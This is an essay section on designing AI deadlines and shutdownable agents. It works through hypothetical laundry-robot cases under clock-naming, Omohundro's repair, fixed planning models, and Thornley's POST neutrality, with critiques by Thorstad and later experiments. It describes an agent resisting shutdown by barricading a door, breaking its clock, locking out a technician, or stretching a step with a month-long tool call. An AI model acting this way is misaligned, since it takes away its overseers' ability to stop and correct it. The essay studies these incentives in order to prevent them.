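A penalty for running late has to be large enough to outweigh every interpretation of the deadline that the agent takes seriously. If the designers could leave the agent with only one interpretation, a much smaller penalty would be enough.

### Naming a physical clock

The most direct method is to write a particular clock into the utility function. In one forum proposal, an agent earns as much money as it can for a day and then switches itself off. A consensus of satellites and deep-space probes determines when the day is over. For the laundry robot, the deadline could be when the median reading of five named satellites reaches 14:10.

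Defining the deadline by satellite time rules out the step count. If a technician suspends the robot's computer from 14:03 to 14:08, the satellites' clocks still reach 14:10 on time, and the robot's 180 unused cycles don't matter. This definition also settles the reference frame for anything near Earth, because the satellites keep a single timescale. A robot that flew out and back at 0.9c would not postpone its deadline, since its own clock no longer counts.

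The method leaves more ambiguity if the robot is in a simulated laundry, because "the satellites" could then mean either the simulated ones above the laundry or the real ones above the designers.

The designers also have to choose whether the deadline depends on the satellites' time or on the signal the robot receives. If the deadline comes when the robot receives a 14:10 signal, the robot can postpone it by lining the laundry room with foil. If the deadline depends on the satellites' time, foil doesn't help, but the robot can doubt the signal. In an earlier example, five independent clocks reduced a 10% doubt to about one in 86 billion. Signals from five satellites are less independent because they all pass through the robot's receiver. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the receiver is broken and shows a time after 14:10 whatever the satellites send. The doubt then can't fall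 below about one in 9,000, however many satellites the robot consults, which is enough to keep it folding under a flat deadline.

Putting the clock on a distant probe protects it from the robot. No influence travels faster than light, so a robot that starts at 14:00 can't affect a clock more than ten light-minutes away until after 14:10. Voyager 1, at about one light-day, is far enough away for a deadline of one day. But its signals also take about a day to arrive, so the robot would have to work out its deadline from old signals.

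### Stopping at the earliest clock

Designers who can't decide on one clock could list several and count only the shirts folded before the first one reaches its limit. For example, the laundry robot's time could be up at 14:10, after 600 cycles, or after ten minutes on a clock it carries, whichever comes first.

The robot could gain time under this rule only by slowing down all of the clocks. It no longer gains from planning for a day within one cycle, making a six-hour tool call or travelling close to the speed of light, because the wall clock keeps running.

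The rule also greatly reduces the robot's remaining doubt. A shirt folded at 14:12 counts only if no limit has passed, so the robot's 180 unused cycles are worthless unless the wall clock is wrong. If the chance of that is one in a million, carrying on is worth twelve millionths of a shirt, compared with 1.2 shirts when the robot had a 10% credence that its deadline was in steps. Under a flat deadline, the robot still folds, but a loss of a thousandth of a shirt per minute would now stop it.

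Google's Spanner, a database spread across many data centres, is a precedent for acting cautiously on uncertain clocks. Its time service, TrueTime, uses GPS receivers and atomic clocks to return an interval that should contain the true time. Google's engineers reported in 2012 that the possible error was usually between 1 and 7 milliseconds. Before Spanner makes a change visible, it waits until the whole interval is later than the change's timestamp, which ensures that the stamped time has passed.

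A deadline needs the opposite test. The robot should stop as soon as any part of the interval reaches 14:10, because the deadline might then have passed. If its clock could be up to 30 seconds fast or slow, it stops when the clock shows 14:09:30 and gives up two of its 32 shirts.

The robot can lose much more work when the clocks run at different rates. If a technician suspends the computer for five minutes, the robot's time is still up at 14:10, and it has folded 12 shirts instead of 32. If someone installs a processor that runs ten cycles a second, the step limit ends the run after one minute, with about three shirts folded. The designers could raise the step limit to 900 cycles, but the robot could then run for longer if the wall clock failed. Each extra clock can also fail. With four clocks, each with a 1% chance of jumping ahead, about 4% of runs would end early.

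Host time doesn't fit into the list because the robot can't read the host's clock. If the robot's world ran 1,000 times slower than the host, ten host minutes would pass in 0.6 seconds of simulated time. A robot that had to stop as soon as the host deadline might have passed would have almost no time to act. The rule therefore covers wall-clock time, steps and the choice of reference frame, but not the level of simulation.

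TrueTime's interval is reliable only if no clock drifts faster than a limit the engineers set. They accepted this assumption because their records showed that processors failed more often than clocks. An expected-utility maximiser can't rule out a larger error, but its utility function can ignore the worlds in which one occurs.

### Giving no value to unexpected worlds

Omohundro's repair for his chess machine gave no utility to worlds unlike the one its designers assumed. Let A stand for their assumptions. The expected utility of an action a is then

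EU(a) = P(A) × E[U(a) | A]

where P(A) is the agent's credence that the assumptions are true, and E[U(a) | A] is the expected utility of a if they are. If the agent can't affect whether they are true, P(A) cancels out, as the credence in a single open reading did, and the agent acts as if it were certain of A.

This result disturbed Omohundro, who compared it to the choice in the film *The Matrix* between a pleasant simulation and an unpleasant reality. An agent that gets utility only in the simulation has no reason to give up anything to learn that it is in the real world.

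For many purposes this is a serious defect. In the same talk, Omohundro recalled Lord Kelvin's remark in 1900, just before relativity and quantum mechanics, that physics had nothing new to discover. Designers at that time might have assumed that all accurate clocks agree, and their machine would have acted on that assumption regardless of the evidence. If it later built navigation satellites, it would have had to treat the 38 microseconds their clocks gain each day as a fault.

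For a deadline, however, this lack of interest is useful, since the original danger was that the chess machine would use up the universe checking whether a year had passed. Suppose A consists of the assumptions that the laundry robot is not in a simulation and that its clock is right to within a second. Once the clock shows 14:10:01, the deadline has passed in every world that the robot values. Folding is then worth no more than switching off, so even a tiny bonus for switching off is enough to make the robot do it. The robot would also behave the same way in a simulated test as in a real laundry, which would make the test more informative. Omohundro's worry doesn't rule out this fix for deadlines, provided that A contains only assumptions that bear on the deadline.

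The repair also requires A to cover every way the robot could be wrong about the time. If A doesn't include the condition that the robot has read the display correctly, after 14:10 the robot acts entirely on the chance that it has misread the display.

The robot may also be able to make A false. If its off switch jams and it is about to lose 400 shirts for running late, it could break its own clock, which would make A false and its utility zero. The designers could prevent this by letting A describe only facts settled before the robot started, such as how someone set the clock, but A would then not cover faults that develop later.

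The off switch has a similar problem. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, discusses earlier proposals for agents that act as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down. Such agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. If, according to A, the laundry robot's off switch works, the robot has no reason to build a guard in case the switch fails, but it also has no reason to repair the switch.

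Finally, the repair deals with doubts about the world, but the robot may be unsure what its deadline means. A world in which a technician suspends a computer for five minutes is ordinary, and both the wall clock and the cycle counter are correct in it, so A can't exclude the step-count reading unless the designers say which clock they mean. The repair works best together with a named clock, because naming the clock excludes the step count and fixes the frame, while the repair removes the value of simulated worlds and false signals.

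### Planning inside a fixed model

Omohundro's repair leaves strange possibilities in the agent's beliefs but gives them no value. Designers could instead leave them out of the agent's planning model. The finite-horizon Bellman equation already does this, because the program supplies the time t and the model cannot represent the possibility that t is wrong.

Suppose the laundry robot's program calculates t from the wall clock, in seconds since 14:00. At 14:10 the planner receives t = 600 and every action has a value of exactly zero, so the designers can make switching off the default when actions tie. If they take t from the cycle counter instead, the suspended robot carries on until 14:15. Either way, the designers choose what t refers to, and the model contains no other frames or levels of simulation. If it also contains no action that changes t, the planner never considers tampering with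 the clock.

The disadvantage is that the robot relies entirely on t. If t comes from the cycle counter and a technician restores an old backup, the robot repeats the lost steps without detecting the error. The designers would need a separate device to catch such errors.

A more serious difficulty is that a capable robot would probably learn its model from experience, and the model might then include more than its designers intended. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, but it probably also learns to anticipate the rest of the sentence because this helps. The laundry robot could likewise learn that t comes from a clock and that clocks can be wrong. If it then had a one-in-a-million credence that t was really below 600, its options would no longer be exactly tied, and it would have a reason to keep folding.

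Training the robot to be certain of t would not be safe either. Thornley warns that designers may fail to instil a false belief, that the agent may later discover it is false, and that the belief may distort its other beliefs. For example, an agent certain that shutdown was impossible might invent new laws of physics to explain why.

Even a robot that is always certain of t may not know what to do at step 601 if all its training runs ended at step 600. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about states an agent never met in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in training. In some new situations, most of those reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

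Thorstad rejects this assumption because trained models apply what they have learned to new cases. He argues that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. He is probably right about the snakes, but the same tendency could work against the designers here. The laundry robot has folded shirts for hundreds of steps, so it would naturally fold another at step 601. To teach it otherwise, the designers would have to continue some training runs past the deadline and reward the robot for being off.

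### Making the agent neutral about when it stops

Thornley's own proposal doesn't need a deadline in the utility function. People decide when to switch the agent off, and its training makes it neutral about when they do. He calls a possible run of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. He wants the agent to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST, which means that

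- it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

An agent can rarely choose a length outright. By Cromwell's rule, it should give every possible length some probability whatever it does, so its actions can only change how likely each length is. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between the lengths won't give anything up to change those probabilities. He compares the agent to someone who spins a wheel to decide the flavour of a free ice cream. If they have no preference between the flavours, they won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

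With a few more conditions, including transitive preferences, he proves a result called Neutrality+. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser ranks an action a by

Σ_l P(l | a) × u_l(a)

where P(l | a) is the probability that the run has length l if the agent takes action a, and u_l(a) is the expected utility of a in that case. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks actions by

Σ_l u_l(a)

which leaves out the probabilities. The designers can still give some lengths more weight by adjusting the scale of u_l. The agent behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when its shutdown comes, although it may know perfectly well that it can.

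Suppose the laundry robot values every shirt it folds before shutdown. At 14:09 it has folded 28, and someone is coming to switch it off at 14:10. If it keeps folding, there is a 99% chance its run ends at 14:10 and a 1% chance it lasts until 14:20. If it spends the next minute barricading the door, these probabilities are reversed.

| Action at 14:09 | Shirts if the run ends at 14:10 | Shirts if the run ends at 14:20 | Expected shirts |
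|---|---|---|---|
| Keep folding | 32 | 72 | 32.4 |
| Barricade the door | 28 | 68 | 67.6 |

An ordinary maximiser barricades the door. If the two lengths have equal weight, a robot that satisfies Neutrality+ compares 32 + 72 = 104 for folding with 28 + 68 = 96 for barricading, so it keeps folding and lets the person switch it off. The robot has no reason to resist when it doubts whether 14:10 has passed, because its utility function does not depend on 14:10. The people can use any clock to decide when to switch it off, but the robot carries on if they forget to come.

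### Which clock measures the length of a run

Thornley's formal definition counts timesteps. He also allows designers to define shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, with "never" as one possible length. Neither definition covers the case where timesteps vary in duration, so that two runs with the same number of steps can last different numbers of minutes.

The choice of clock makes no difference to whether the robot builds the barricade. Building it loses the robot four shirts whether the lengths are 600 and 1,200 cycles or ten and twenty minutes, so even a robot that was unsure which clock measured the length would keep folding.

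The choice of clock matters when an action changes a run's length on one clock but not on another. Suppose the robot checks for a shutdown signal only at the end of each step, and the signal arrives during step 500. The robot could finish the step in a second, or extend it with a tool call that lasts a month while a helper folds shirts. If length is measured in steps, the two runs are equally long, so the robot prefers the one with more shirts and delays its shutdown by a month. If length is measured in wall-clock time, the runs differ in length, so the robot won't give up any shirts to make the longer one more likely. Similarly, if length is measured in the robot's proper time, the robot can travel fast to delay its shutdown as measured by Earth's clocks.

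Measuring length in wall-clock time causes a different problem. Thornley notes that neutral agents still have a reason to avoid damage that doesn't count as shutdown. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once, with a 50% chance of four units of utility and a 50% chance of none, or wait and get three for certain. Shutdown comes at the same time either way, so it waits. By the same reasoning, a five-minute suspension would lose the laundry robot 20 shirts in a run that ends at 14:20, so it has a reason to lock the technician out. If length is measured in steps, the suspension uses none, and the robot has no such reason. The designers could therefore count steps and strictly limit how long each one can last.

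The possibility of a simulation can still affect how far ahead the robot plans. If host time measures the length of a run, a world that runs faster than its host gives the robot more folding time in a run of the same length. But the robot has no reason to give up anything for a longer run, so this possibility doesn't make it resist shutdown.

### The cost of neutrality

Neutral agents can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing makes immediate shutdown very likely, but a neutral agent steals anyway because, however long it runs, it ends up with a dollar more than if it had been honest. Thornley replies that people can then switch it off and retrain it to care about honesty.

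He also describes an agent that builds a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf, but only if a coin toss goes well. Good outcomes then make up a larger share of the long runs, and the agent's expected earnings in those runs rise from $2.50 to $3.33. If the robot costs $1 to build, which is more than the gain, the agent doesn't build it. Thornley thinks such arrangements will usually be costly enough to discourage agents from making them.

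In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. train neutral agents with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing lengths at random. In tests, simple agents that collect coins on a grid learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins effectively whatever the length.

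Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents much less useful. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many extra coins the longer run offers. The objection is fair when the designers would welcome a longer run. It has less force when they want the agent to stop on time, because they didn't want it to stay on for the extra coins.

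*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to larger reinforcement-learning agents and language models. According to an update to the paper's online summary, dated 7 October 2026, the order of the options partly explained some of the earlier language-model results. The researchers repeated the experiments with bigger models and a random order, and again found that neutrality and usefulness carried over to new situations. Their reinforcement-learning agents were 11% or 17% more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the training algorithm. However, this measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best possible performance in a run of the same length, so it leaves out the loss Thorstad describes. The grid tests also can't show whether an agent is neutral about steps or about minutes, because time on the grid is measured only in steps.
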